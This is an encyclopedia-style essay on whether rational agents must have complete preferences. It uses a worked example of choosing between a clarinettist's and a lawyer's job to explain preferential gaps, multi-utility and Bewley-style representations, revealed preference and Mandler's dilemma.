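# Whether Rationality Requires Complete Preferences

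## What completeness says and what a gap in preferences is

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, usually a person, should choose given what the agent believes and wants. Most of it starts from preferences, which are comparisons of the form "this agent prefers X to Y". Completeness is the condition that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. It is one of the axioms, or basic assumptions, of expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern put the theory into its modern form in 1944.

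Philosophers and economists disagree about whether a rational agent must have complete preferences. Someone weighing a career in law against a career in music may find that neither option appeals more, but that they don't appeal equally either. Defenders of completeness hold that this person is making a mistake or has misdescribed their preferences, while opponents see no error in either the preferences or the description.

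### Weak preference and its four cases

Decision theorists usually take weak preference as basic and define the other preference relations from it. X is weakly preferred to Y, written X ≿ Y, when X is at least as preferred as Y. For any two options X and Y, there are four possibilities: only X ≿ Y holds, only Y ≿ X holds, both hold, or neither holds.

| X ≿ Y? | Y ≿ X? | The agent's attitude | Written |
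|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | strict preference for X | X ≻ Y |
| no | yes | strict preference for Y | Y ≻ X |
| yes | yes | indifference | X ∼ Y |
| no | no | preferential gap | X ∥ Y |

Completeness requires that, for all options X and Y, X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X (or both). This excludes only the case where neither holds, so an equivalent requirement is that, for all X and Y, either X ≻ Y, or X ∼ Y, or Y ≻ X. Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff give both versions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Preferences* (2006).

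The axiom demands more for some sets of options than for others. Steele and Stefánsson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), find it fairly compelling when the options are all investment portfolios, but much less so when an agent has to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty.

A preferential gap is a fact about an agent's attitudes. Philosophers also ask whether the options themselves can be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Incomparability concerns the value of the options, and it could hold even if an agent ranked them.

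### Telling a gap from indifference

Gaps and indifference are easy to confuse. In both cases the agent has no strict preference between X and Y, and if either relation holds between X and Y, it also holds between Y and X. Gustafsson (2022) notes in *Money-Pump Arguments* that if gaps had only these features, completeness would be a matter of labels. We could relabel every case of indifference as a gap for an agent with complete preferences, and the agent would then violate completeness even though nothing had changed in practice.

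The usual way to tell indifference from a gap is to improve one option slightly. A sweetening of an option is a version that differs only in being better in one respect the agent cares about, and a souring differs only in being worse in one such respect. Any sweetening or souring breaks indifference. For example, if an agent is indifferent between two banknotes of equal value, adding a penny to either one makes the agent prefer it. If the agent instead has a gap between two options, at least some sweetenings or sourings leave the gap in place.

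Transitivity is the condition that if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z. It implies that an agent who is indifferent between two options strictly prefers an improved version of either one to the other. Suppose an agent is indifferent between Y and Z, and strictly prefers Y+, a sweetened version of Y, to Y. Then Y+ ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, so Y+ ≿ Z. If Z ≿ Y+ also held, then Y ≿ Z and Z ≿ Y+ would give Y ≿ Y+, which contradicts the strict preference for Y+ over Y. So the agent strictly prefers Y+ to Z. An agent with transitive preferences who prefers Y+ to Y, but does not prefer Y+ to Z, is therefore not indifferent between Y and Z.

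Gustafsson stipulates that a preference gap must be robust to some sourings. If every souring of either option, however small, would make the agent prefer the other, he counts the agent as indifferent between them. He also makes the substantive assumption that this robustness is two-sided. If a gap between X and Y survives some souring of X, it should also survive some souring of Y, because whatever makes the comparison perplexing ought to affect both options alike.

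### Three jobs

The philosopher Joseph Raz used the choice between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist to argue that some options are incomparable, and Andersson and Hsieh, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, treat his case as the model for many later ones. Numbers make it easier to follow. Score each job on pay and on meaning:

- the clarinettist's job, C, scores 4 for pay and 8 for meaning;
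- the lawyer's job, L, scores 8 for pay and 4 for meaning;
- a better-paid lawyer's job, L+, scores 9 for pay and 4 for meaning.

The value of a job is *w* × pay + (1 − *w*) × meaning, where *w* is the weight on pay. An agent with a single weight could rank all three jobs, but this agent accepts every weight from 0.3 to 0.7 and rejects more extreme ones. The agent counts X as at least as preferred as Y exactly when X's value is at least as high as Y's at every accepted weight. Each job's value changes linearly with *w*, so it is enough to compare the jobs at 0.3 and 0.7.

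| Weight on pay | C | L | L+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6.8 | 5.2 | 5.5 |
| 0.7 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 7.5 |

L+ ranks above L at both ends of the range of weights, and so at every weight between them, which means the agent strictly prefers L+ to L. But C ranks above L at 0.3 and below it at 0.7, so neither is at least as preferred as the other (C ∥ L). The same is true of C and L+. The raise improves the lawyer's job without making the agent prefer it to the clarinet, which is characteristic of a gap in preferences.

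By contrast, an agent who gave pay and meaning equal weight would score C and L at 6 and L+ at 6.5. The agent would therefore be indifferent between C and L and strictly prefer L+ to C. Any raise, however small, would produce this preference.

If the lawyer's meaning score stays at 4, the gap exists only while the lawyer's pay is between about 5.7 and 13.3. Once pay reaches about 13.3, the lawyer's job is level with the clarinet at a weight of 0.3 and ahead at every higher weight, so the agent prefers it. If pay falls to about 5.7, the agent prefers the clarinet. An agent with gaps can therefore still have a preference in most comparisons, including comparisons between law and music.

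The example leaves open why the agent accepts a range of weights, and gaps can have different causes. Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff sort gaps by how they might close. Some can close in only one way, because the agent has a complete underlying ranking and would find it on reflection or with more information. Others could close in several ways, and nothing yet determines which. Some may not close at all, because the agent cannot compare the options' advantages. They give the case of someone who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. In *Reason and Justice* (2016), the economist Amartya Sen similarly calls incompleteness "tentative" when the agent is still looking for facts or thinking, and "assertive" when the agent has reasoned as far as possible and the options remain unranked.

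### The four axioms and the single utility function

Von Neumann and Morgenstern were concerned with lotteries, options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities. A sure outcome counts as a lottery with one prize. Their theorem, in the form that Steele and Stefánsson give it, has four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, at least one is at least as preferred as the other.
- Transitivity: if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z.
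- Continuity: if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then there is some probability at which the agent is indifferent between Y and a gamble that yields X with that probability and Z otherwise.
- Independence: if X ≿ Y, then mixing each of them, in the same proportion, with the same third lottery leaves the mixture containing X at least as preferred as the mixture containing Y.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function, which assigns one number to each outcome, such that the agent always ranks lotteries by expected utility. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of the utilities of its prizes, each multiplied by its probability.

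Representing an agent's preferences with one number per option requires completeness. Given any two real numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. So if a single function *u* represents the agent, in the sense that X ≿ Y exactly when *u*(X) ≥ *u*(Y), the agent's preferences have no gaps. Gaps can't be represented by giving both options the same number. In the jobs example, that would mean *u*(C) = *u*(L) and *u*(C) = *u*(L+), hence *u*(L) = *u*(L+), although the agent strictly prefers L+ to L.

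The way utilities are measured shows what goes wrong. Imagine a lottery between a superb job, scoring 10 on both counts, and a dreadful one, scoring 0 on both. The utility of C, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the chance of the superb job that would leave the agent indifferent between the lottery and C. For an agent with complete preferences who satisfies the other axioms, there is exactly one such chance. Suppose instead that the agent with the range of weights applies each weight to lotteries by taking expected values. This agent prefers C when the chance is below 0.52 and the lottery when it is above 0.68. Between those values there is a gap in the agent's preferences rather than a single point of indifference. L has the same range as C, while the range for L+ runs from 0.55 to 0.75. The ranges for L and L+ overlap heavily even though the agent definitely prefers L+, so replacing each utility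 with an interval would lose information about the agent's preferences.

A single function can still assign a higher number to X than to Y whenever the agent strictly prefers X to Y, as the equal-weights function does for L+ and L. But that function also places L+ above C, where the agent has no preference. It describes a completion of the agent's preferences, which is a complete ranking that keeps every preference the agent has and fills the gaps. Recovering the original preferences requires a set of functions, here one for each accepted weight. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved a general theorem of this kind in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*.

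### Choosing without a best option

An agent with gaps in its preferences would be unable to act if a rational choice had to be a choice of the best option, meaning one at least as preferred as every alternative. When the choice is between C and L, neither option is best in this sense.

A weaker standard is that the chosen option be maximal, meaning that the agent prefers no available alternative to it. With complete and transitive preferences, every maximal option is also a best one, but with gaps it may not be. When the choice is between C and L, both jobs are maximal and neither is best. If L+ is also available, L is no longer maximal, since the agent prefers L+ to it, but C and L+ both are, so the agent may take either.

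Sen argues that maximality is all that reasoned choice needs. He describes a man, Ashraf, who can prevent one of two terrorist attacks but not both. One would destroy the ancient city of Nineveh without killing anyone, and the other would kill a thousand people elsewhere. After thinking it through, Ashraf concludes that neither outcome is at least as good as the other. He is still confident that losing Nineveh is better than losing the whole of Iraq, and if such worse outcomes are also available, he has good reason to avoid them and settle for one of the two he cannot rank. Sen makes a similar point about Buridan's ass, the donkey that starved because it could not work out which of two haystacks was better. The donkey did not need to rank the haystacks to see that going to either was better than starving.

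Choosing by maximality can violate a condition that choice theorists call property β, which requires that if two options are both acceptable in a smaller set, then in a larger set either both are acceptable or neither is. From C and L alone, the agent may choose either, but once L+ is added, C remains permissible and L does not. Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff report that choosing maximal options satisfies property β only when preferences are complete and transitive. Whether the violation is a defect is debatable. Here it has an innocent explanation, since L+ improves on the lawyer's job and has no bearing on the clarinet. A more serious worry is that an agent who picks freely among maximal options over several choices might be exposed to a money pump, a sequence of offers, known in advance, that leads an agent to pay for what it could have kept for free.

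### What "preference" means

Whether anyone could violate completeness depends heavily on what a preference is, and writers have meant at least three things by the word.

Many economists treat a preference as a disposition to choose. On the simplest version of this approach, X counts as at least as preferred as Y if the agent chooses X from some set that also contains Y. Completeness then follows almost automatically, because an agent who must choose between two options will take one of them. Our agent has to take some job, and the job taken counts as at least as preferred as the other.

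Preference can also be a mental ranking that helps to explain choices but is distinct from them. One reason to distinguish the two is that people seem to have preferences between things they could never choose between, such as which prize a lottery ticket will win. Gustafsson takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two options mentally if one were to compare them. On this reading, someone could have complete preferences without storing a ranking of all possible options. It would be enough to have a procedure for ranking any two options when comparing them, just as a calculator works out each sum on request instead of storing them all.

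Finally, a preference can be a judgement that one option is better, or more worth choosing, than another. Such a judgement can differ from a mental ranking, as when a smoker ranks a cigarette above going without but judges that going without would be better. According to Steele and Stefánsson, most philosophers and decision theorists think of preference as a kind of judgement that explains choice. It is easy to imagine gaps in preferences of this kind, because a person can decline to judge. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, also remarks that preference in the psychological sense, unlike revealed preference, is naturally taken to be incomplete.

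Whether agents have gaps in their preferences is a separate question from whether they can have them without being irrational. Evidence about behaviour bears mainly on the first question, and even there it is hard to interpret. Cailloux and Destercke (2018), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, point out that people who face the same choice repeatedly often take one option on some occasions and the other on the rest. This could be a sign of a gap or random noise around a complete ranking, although they add that choices shift systematically with the way the options are presented, which noise alone would not explain. Blume, Easley and Halpern (2009), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, argue that we recognise indecisiveness in ourselves and in others, and that a theory meant to describe people's tastes should allow for it.

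None of this shows that gaps are permissible, since people also reason badly about probability and nobody infers that the laws of probability are optional. An argument that gaps are permissible has to rest on a view about what rationality requires. Steele and Stefánsson report that many philosophers think rationality constrains the judgements an agent has actually made but does not require the agent to make them. If that is right, the person who cannot rank law against music has broken no rule, even if everyone else could rank the two easily.

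## Early doubts and utility theory without the axiom

Von Neumann and Morgenstern, who helped build expected utility theory, had doubts about its completeness axiom. *Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø, 2022) quotes them as granting that a person may be unable to say which of two alternatives he prefers, and also unable to say that they are equally desirable. They wrote that a theory that allows for such cases "may even in a way be more realistic", but they kept the axiom. They doubted whether it describes people accurately, which leaves open whether people with incomplete preferences are making a mistake.

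In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage extended the theory to choices without given probabilities. His agents choose between acts, each of which assigns a consequence to every way the world might turn out. Savage was somewhat tempted to treat preference among acts as a partial ordering, which leaves some pairs unranked, because this would represent feelings of indecision that we may hesitate to call indifference. He guessed that the idea would prove "a blind alley" that took away much of the theory's power and made it little more realistic, if at all. But he added that only an enthusiastic attempt to develop it could shed real light on the matter.

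Savage's theory excludes gaps through transitivity. His basic relation is "is not preferred to". Nobody can prefer X to Y and Y to X at the same time, so of any two acts at least one is not preferred to the other, which makes the relation complete. In the jobs example, L+ is not preferred to C, and C is not preferred to L, so transitivity would imply that L+ is not preferred to L. But the agent does prefer L+ to L. When Savage explained why he wanted his preferences to be consistent, he described finding that he preferred *f* to *g*, *g* to *h* and *h* to *f*, and feeling much as he did when he noticed a contradiction in his beliefs. The agent in the jobs example has no such cycle, so this discomfort gives it no reason to fill the gap.

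In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), the mathematician Robert Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. In the passage, which *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* quotes at length, he held that several of the axioms describe real life inaccurately, but that completeness is also hard to accept as a norm. He asked whether rationality demands a definite comparison between all possible lotteries, even when they involve only a few basic alternatives.

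Completeness is a much stronger requirement when it covers lotteries. Three prizes are enough to generate infinitely many lotteries, and an agent who can rank all of them must have exact break-even points. When the agent in the jobs example compares C with a gamble on the superb job, it has a gap between chances of 0.52 and 0.68. Completeness would shrink that gap to a single, exact switching point. One could doubt that rationality requires this much precision and still think that law and music are comparable. Aumann appeals to the reader's judgement and offers no proof, but later writers, including the economists Truman Bewley and Michael Mandler, have shared that judgement.

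### A utility function that works in one direction

Aumann's paper also began the exploration that Savage had called for. It develops a utility theory that parallels von Neumann and Morgenstern's without assuming completeness. Aumann obtained a utility function that gives X a higher expected utility than Y if the agent strictly prefers X, and an equal one if the agent is indifferent between them. The converse does not hold, so the function does not match the agent's preferences exactly. For instance, the equal-weights function ranks L+ above C, although the agent does not prefer L+ to C.

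Such a function is still useful for making decisions. Suppose an agent picks an available option with the highest expected utility according to the function. That choice is always maximal, because any option the agent strictly preferred to it would have a higher expected utility. But we can't tell from the function which of its comparisons are the agent's own and which merely fill gaps.

Two years later, Aumann (1964) reported in a correction to *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* that another of its results, Theorem B, was false as stated. The theorem holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preference order, as they do in the jobs example. It also holds if either of two stronger conditions replaces the paper's Archimedean assumption, a form of continuity that, roughly, rules out prizes so good or so bad that even a tiny chance of one outweighs everything else.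 Theorem C needed a corresponding change, but the one-way result was unaffected.

Continuity causes another problem when preferences are incomplete. One common form of continuity requires a strict preference to hold after any small enough change to the options. The other requires weak preference to hold in the limit, so if X is at least as preferred as each of a series of options that converge on Y, then X is at least as preferred as Y, and likewise with the roles reversed. The two forms are equivalent for complete preferences. But Karni and Vierø recount that David Schmeidler proved in 1971 that a transitive preference relation satisfying both forms must be complete if the domain of options has no breaks and at least one option is strictly preferred to another.

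The jobs example shows why. If the lawyer's meaning score stays at 4 while the pay gradually rises, the gap with C ends when pay reaches 13⅓. If the agent strictly prefers the lawyer's job at exactly that level, any pay cut, however small, removes the preference, and continuity fails in its first form. If the agent does not even weakly prefer the job at that level, despite preferring it at every higher one, continuity fails in its second form. Indifference at 13⅓ would satisfy both forms, but transitivity would then require the agent to prefer C at any slightly lower pay, where it actually has a gap.

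Many theories of incomplete preference therefore keep the limit condition and accept that some strict preferences are fragile. Karni and Vierø instead take strict preference as basic and count X as weakly preferred to Y when every option the agent strictly prefers to X is also strictly preferred to Y. Both forms of continuity can then hold even when preferences are incomplete. However, under this definition the agent weakly prefers the lawyer's job at 13⅓ to C without strictly preferring it or being indifferent between the two, which the usual definitions do not allow.

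### Unanimity among utility functions

The theorem of Dubra and colleagues recovers the agent's preferences exactly, by using a set of utility functions. It keeps the standard axioms apart from completeness:

- Weak preference is transitive, and every lottery is at least as preferred as itself.
- Independence, in both directions: mixing in a third lottery neither creates nor removes a weak preference.
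- Continuity, in the limit form: if each lottery in one sequence is at least as preferred as its counterpart in another, the same holds of the lotteries on which the two sequences converge.

The prizes must also form what mathematicians call a compact metric space. Any finite list of prizes qualifies, and so does every sum of money from nothing to a million pounds. Under these conditions there is a set *U* of utility functions such that

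X ≿ Y if and only if the expected utility of X is at least that of Y for every *u* in *U*.

This is a multi-utility representation, in which one option ranks at least as high as another only when every utility function in a set assigns it at least as much utility.

The reasoning behind the theorem is easiest to follow when there are finitely many prizes, a case that Nau (2006) treats geometrically in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*. Moving from lottery Y to lottery X shifts probability from some prizes to others. Independence implies that whether the agent finds a shift acceptable depends on neither the starting lottery nor the size of the shift. Transitivity ensures that two acceptable shifts add up to an acceptable one. The acceptable shifts therefore form a convex cone, the many-dimensional version of a wedge, and continuity ensures that the cone includes its boundary. By a standard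 theorem of geometry, any such cone is the overlap of half-spaces, each containing the shifts that do not lower expected utility according to one utility function. If the agent's preferences are complete, every shift or its reverse is acceptable, so the cone is a half-space and one utility function is enough.

In the job example, the wedge is the set of trades between pay and meaning that the agent finds acceptable. The agent is willing to give up one point of pay for at least 2.33 points of meaning, and prefers to refuse if it would gain about 0.43 points or less. Between those amounts it has a gap. An agent with a single weight would be indifferent at one exchange rate.

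The rule also extends the agent's preferences to lotteries. Compare an even chance of L+ or C with an even chance of L or C:

| Weight on pay | L+ or C | L or C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6.15 | 6.0 |
| 0.7 | 6.35 | 6.0 |

The lottery containing L+ scores higher at both extreme weights, so the agent prefers it, even though it cannot rank C against either of the lawyer's jobs. Independence alone implies the same preference, since the agent prefers L+ to L and the two lotteries are otherwise identical. The lottery between L and C is worth exactly 6 at every weight, because law's advantage in pay cancels the clarinet's advantage in meaning. The agent is so indifferent between this lottery and a sure job that scores 6 on both counts, even though it cannot rank that job against either of the lottery's prizes.

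Suppose there is also a teaching job that scores 5.9 on both counts. In a choice between C, L and teaching, all three are maximal, since teaching scores lower than L when the weight on pay is high but higher when it is low, and the reverse holds for C. Yet teaching is not the best of the three at any accepted weight, because C or L always scores at least 6. An agent who maximised any one of the accepted functions would therefore never choose teaching, while one who required only a maximal option might. If the agent can also toss a coin between C and L, teaching is no longer maximal, because the toss is worth 6 at every weight. The agent then prefers the toss to teaching but prefers neither of its possible results to teaching, a pattern that *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* gives reasons to reject.

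### How unique the set is

Multiplying an ordinary utility function by a positive number or adding a constant to it doesn't change the preferences it represents, so the function is unique only up to such rescaling. Dubra and colleagues prove that their set of functions is unique in a looser sense. Two sets represent the same preferences exactly when averaging, rescaling and taking limits generate the same functions from both. In the jobs example, the functions for the weights 0.3 and 0.7 are enough to represent the agent's preferences, since the functions for the weights in between are averages of those two.

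The agent's preferences therefore fix the two extreme weights, which raises a difficulty for anyone who shares Aumann's doubt about precision. An agent with complete preferences needs one exact break-even chance for C. The theorem allows our agent to have a gap instead, but the gap must begin and end at exact points, 0.52 and 0.68. If it is unreasonable to expect a person to locate one exact point, it may be no more reasonable to expect them to locate two.

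### Gaps from tastes and gaps from beliefs

The agent with a range of weights knows what each job offers but cannot settle how much each feature matters. An agent can also have a gap because it does not know what to expect. Suppose the agent who weights pay and meaning equally, for whom L is worth 6 and L+ is worth 6.5, is offered a post, O, at a new orchestra. O is worth 9 if the orchestra survives and 1 if it folds. The evidence is too thin to support a single probability of survival, and the agent accepts every figure from 0.5 to 0.75, so the expected value of O runs from 5 to 7. Both L and L+ fall within that range, so the agent has a gap between O and L that the lawyer's raise does not close.

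Bewley developed a theory of gaps of this kind in the 1980s. Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, state his rule: X is at least as preferred as Y when its expected utility is at least as high under every probability distribution the agent has in mind. The rule again requires unanimity, but across many probability distributions with one utility function, rather than across many utility functions with one distribution. Nau points out that the mathematics is the same with the roles of probability and utility reversed.

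Evidence can close a gap that comes from beliefs, however. If the agent saw the orchestra's accounts and settled on a 0.7 chance of survival, O would be worth 6.6 and the agent would prefer it even to L+. No fact about the orchestra's finances would help an undecided agent decide how to weigh pay against meaning. Someone who thinks rational agents may suspend judgement when evidence is poor could therefore accept gaps that come from beliefs and still hold that an agent ought to know its own tastes.

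Karni and Vierø propose separate measures of incomplete beliefs and incomplete tastes. To measure incomplete beliefs about an event, they compare a bet on the event with lotteries that offer the same prizes at known chances. The measure is the width of the range of chances over which the agent prefers neither the bet nor the lottery, which for the orchestra's survival is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. To measure incomplete tastes, they compare a lottery with sure sums of money and take the width of the range of sums over which the agent prefers neither. In a simple model of investment, they find that greater incompleteness makes an investor's holdings harder to predict and slower to change when prices change.

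Karni and Vierø also describe an experiment in which Cettolin and Riedl asked people to choose between a bet on an uncertain event and each of a series of lotteries with known chances, or to take an even mixture of the two. About half of the subjects chose the mixture several times but in some instances refused to pay to keep it, which fits incomplete preferences. Someone who simply liked to hedge should have been willing to pay something, and someone with complete preferences should have been indifferent between the bet and only one of the lotteries. This behaviour suggests gaps in the subjects' preferences, although carelessness about small stakes could explain some of it.

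When an agent's beliefs and tastes are both unsettled, the natural representation is a set of pairs, each consisting of one probability distribution and one utility function. Nau shows that deleting the completeness axiom from the usual theory is not enough to get this representation. The usual theory includes a state-independence axiom, under which the agent's ranking of two prizes is the same in every state of the world. Together with completeness and the other axioms, state-independence separates the agent's beliefs from its tastes. Without completeness, it guarantees only that at least one such pair agrees with the agent's preferences, and the full representation may need functions that can't be separated into a probability distribution and a utility function.

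Averaging pairs can produce these functions. Suppose one pair gives the orchestra a 0.5 chance of survival and a middling outcome a utility of 0.2, while another pair has 0.9 and 0.8. An even mixture of the two gives survival a chance of 0.7. In the mixture, the middling outcome has a utility of about 0.59 if the orchestra survives, which is (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8) ÷ 2 ÷ 0.7, but only 0.3 if it folds. The outcome's utility therefore depends on the orchestra's fate in the mixture, although it doesn't in either pair. Nau restores a representation purely in terms of pairs by strengthening the state-independence axiom.

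### Work in 2025 and 2026

In recent work on what completeness adds to the other axioms, Nakamura and Yanagita contrast Bewley's rule, which keeps transitivity but gives up completeness, with one due to Lehrer and Teper. On Lehrer and Teper's rule, X is at least as preferred as Y when its expected utility is at least as high on *some* distribution the agent has in mind. This rule is complete, because on any given distribution one of the two options does at least as well as the other. But it isn't transitive, as the agent with the orchestra's offer shows. L is at least as preferred as O, since at a 0.5 chance of survival L is worth 6 and O only 5. O is at least as preferred as L+, since at a 0.75 chance O is worth 7 and L+ only 6.5. Yet L is not at least as preferred as L+.

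Nakamura and Yanagita study agents who fall between these extremes and consider several sets of probability distributions. Such an agent could test whether X does at least as well as Y under every distribution in at least one set, or whether every set contains some distribution under which X does at least as well. Within this family, an agent with complete preferences can be described as accepting a comparison when either test supports it. If the agent instead satisfies a weakened form of transitivity, which applies only when the first and last options involve no uncertainty about the state of the world, it can be described as judging more cautiously, accepting a comparison only when both tests support it.

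Duarte's *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (November 2026) extends the approach to the foundations of quantum theory. Duarte considers acts whose consequences are possible results of quantum measurements, without assuming that the agent can rank them all. Duarte represents the agent's preferences by a family of pairs, each combining a probability distribution over ordinary states of the world with a density operator, the mathematical description of a quantum system's state. The agent finds one act at least as good as another when it does at least as well under every pair. As in Nau's work, the natural state-independence condition on preferences is too weak without completeness, so Duarte has to impose a stronger one on the utility functions.

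### What a representation can settle

Savage was partly right about what utility theory loses without completeness. No single utility scale can represent incomplete preferences, and several of the other axioms must be stated more carefully or strengthened. But the theory is still useful. It ranks many lotteries, places an improved lottery above the original, and describes exactly where an agent's preferences are incomplete. So one can no longer defend completeness by claiming that a systematic theory of choice requires it.

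A representation theorem shows that preferences satisfying certain axioms have a certain mathematical form. Irrational preferences can have such a form too, so the theorem does not establish that gaps in preferences are rational. Lehrer and Teper's rule, which allows intransitive preferences, has a representation as neat as Bewley's, but someone who thinks rationality requires transitivity would not change their mind because of it.

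A set of utility functions may also represent something other than gaps in an agent's preferences. Nau mentions that incomplete preferences may reflect limits on an agent's powers of discrimination, disagreement among several decision makers, or an observer's partial information about one. In the last case, the decision maker may have a complete ranking, and the set reflects only what the observer doesn't yet know. Duarte starts by dropping the idea that rational agents must have complete preferences, and quotes Aumann's doubts in support. The theorem then shows what follows if rational agents can have incomplete preferences, so the reasons for thinking they can have to come from outside the mathematics.

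## The view that choice makes preferences complete

Economists can describe an agent with gaps in its preferences, but if preference is nothing more than choice, no such agent could exist. Any agent's choices would rank every pair of options, so completeness would be true by definition.

The approach began with the economist Paul Samuelson, who set out in 1938 to explain what consumers buy without relying on utility, which nobody could measure directly. He relied instead on purchases, which anyone could record. If a shopper buys bundle A when bundle B was also affordable, the purchase reveals a preference for A over B, and the economist needs to know nothing else about the shopper's mind. Samuelson did require shoppers to be consistent. Someone who chooses A over B on one occasion must not choose B on another when A is available, a condition economists now call the Weak Axiom of Revealed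 Preference. In the 2000s, Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a similar position in *The Case for Mindless Economics*. They argued that economic models do not describe the mind or brain, so only evidence about choices can count for or against them.

### Why choice might be enough

Suppose an agent has been offered two jobs, C as a clarinettist and L as a lawyer, and must reply by Friday. Letting both offers lapse is a third option, so an agent that does nothing has chosen that option over either job. If the agent takes L but says it cannot rank the two jobs, a revealed-preference theorist will reply that the agent is describing a feeling, which matters to economics only if it affects what the agent does.

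Another argument for completeness is practical and doesn't depend on a definition. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, give the standard justification of the axiom as "eventually, a decision will be made". An adviser might work out only the comparisons that can be firmly defended and leave the rest open. The client still has to act, and may fill in the rest badly, for example by choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. A theory of rational choice that doesn't cover these cases gives no guidance where the client most needs it.

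### What the axiom still demands

Gilboa and colleagues call completeness "almost a truism" when economists read preferences off a consumer's choices. They say it isn't quite empty, because it implicitly requires the agent to make the same choice under the same conditions. An agent that takes law on Monday and the clarinet on Tuesday, when nothing has changed, doesn't consistently choose either one. One choice between two options can never refute completeness. But if an agent has chosen L+ over L and L over teaching, one choice of teaching over L+ refutes transitivity.

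Without this remaining demand, nobody could fail to have complete preferences, so completeness could not be a requirement of rationality. But making the same choice every time is different from having a ranking. An agent could always take whichever job comes first in the alphabet, and so choose the clarinet over law every time, without any view about which is preferable. Changing one's choice is not always a fault either. Someone who is indifferent between two banknotes may take the left one today and the right one tomorrow.

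Actual choices also rank very few pairs. From a shopper's receipts, we can rank each purchase only against what the shopper could have afforded at the time, and most people never have to choose between most pairs of careers. To get a complete ranking, the theorist has to include what the agent *would* choose if offered each pair. This assumes that every pair has a definite answer. An agent torn between C and L may have no settled disposition to take either, and might choose either one depending on its mood.

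Even when people give definite answers, their answers can depend on how they are asked. According to *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, psychologists have found systematic differences between choosing and "matching", in which people adjust one option until it is as good as the other. In one study, Tversky and colleagues asked about two programmes for controlling pollution on a beach. They expected people to favour the programme that did better on pollution, the more prominent criterion, more often when choosing than when matching. Both tasks produce behaviour, so a theorist who defines preference by behaviour has to say which behaviour counts. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce did so by studying preferences in terms of choice and setting judgement aside. This can protect the completeness axiom, but it makes the axiom a claim about only one kind of task.

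### Arbitrary choice and indifference

A revealed-preference theorist can treat changes of choice as indifference. If the agent is willing to take either C or L, each job counts as at least as preferred as the other. But an indifferent agent would choose L+, the lawyer's job with a raise, over C, and this agent is still willing to take either. An agent that picks arbitrarily because it has a preference gap therefore behaves differently from an indifferent one, although the difference doesn't appear in the choice between C and L alone.

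Gilboa and colleagues accept that a decision has to be made, but allow for gaps in preference by giving the agent two rankings. The first contains the comparisons that the agent could convince any reasonable person to accept, given the agent's goals, and it may be incomplete. The second contains the choices that nobody could convince the agent were wrong, and it is complete. They compare the first to criminal law, where a court acquits if guilt remains in doubt, and the second to civil law, where a court has no such default and has to find for one side.

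The orchestra job, O, has an expected value anywhere between 5 and 7, while L is worth 6. In Gilboa and colleagues' model, the ranking that the agent can defend to others leaves O and L unordered. The second ranking is by lowest expected value, which is 5 for O and 6 for L, so the agent takes L. The agent's choices are complete and transitive, but an observer who inferred from them a well-founded preference for law would be mistaken.

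Gilboa and colleagues think that someone who has finished reasoning needs complete preferences to be able to choose. But they argue that a policymaker who is still working out what to do doesn't start with complete preferences, and that a theory meant to help should not assume them.

### Mandler's dilemma

Expected utility theory needs the same preference relation to be both complete and transitive. The economist Michael Mandler argued that no single meaning of "preference" guarantees both. He put his conclusion in the subtitle of *A difficult choice in preference theory* (2001), "rationality implies completeness or transitivity but not both".

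Suppose first that preference means choice. The agent has to take one option from every pair, so completeness is safe. Now suppose that the agent makes three choices:

- from L and C, it takes L;
- from C and L+, it takes C;
- from L+ and L, it takes L+.

The agent has chosen L over C, C over L+, and L+ over L, so its choices are not transitive. But it never took a job it judged worse than the one it turned down. The idea of choosing does not rule out this pattern. A critic could object that the choices do not fit what the agent thinks is good for it, but that objection relies on the judgements that the choice-based definition was meant to do without.

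Suppose instead that preference means a judgement about what is better for the agent. Transitivity then holds, because an agent that judges L+ better for it than L, and L better than a third job, can hardly deny that L+ is better than the third job. But the agent's preferences may be incomplete, because it may have reached no judgement about C and L. Even if it has to take one of them, it can do so without judging that job to be at least as good as the other.

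An argument that relies on choice for completeness and on judgement for transitivity therefore uses two different meanings of preference. A defender of the axioms could add a principle to connect the two, for instance that an agent's choices should always fit some completion of its judgements. An agent that took C over L+ would then also have to take C over L. This principle requires the agent to settle gaps consistently when it chooses, but the agent could do that while still having gaps in its judgements. The principle also needs its own defence, and Mandler (2005), in *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice*, argued that an agent with incomplete preferences can rationally choose intransitively. The usual defence is that inconsistent choices expose the agent to a money pump.

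In *Preference Structures*, Nishimura and Ok (2018) build a theory of choice that uses both meanings. They describe an agent by two relations. The first contains the comparisons that the agent finds obvious, and is transitive but may be incomplete. The second contains the choices an observer could see the agent make between pairs of options, and is complete but may be intransitive. For a board of directors, the first could be the members' unanimous preferences, which may leave many options unranked, and the second could be the results of majority votes, which rank every pair but can form cycles.

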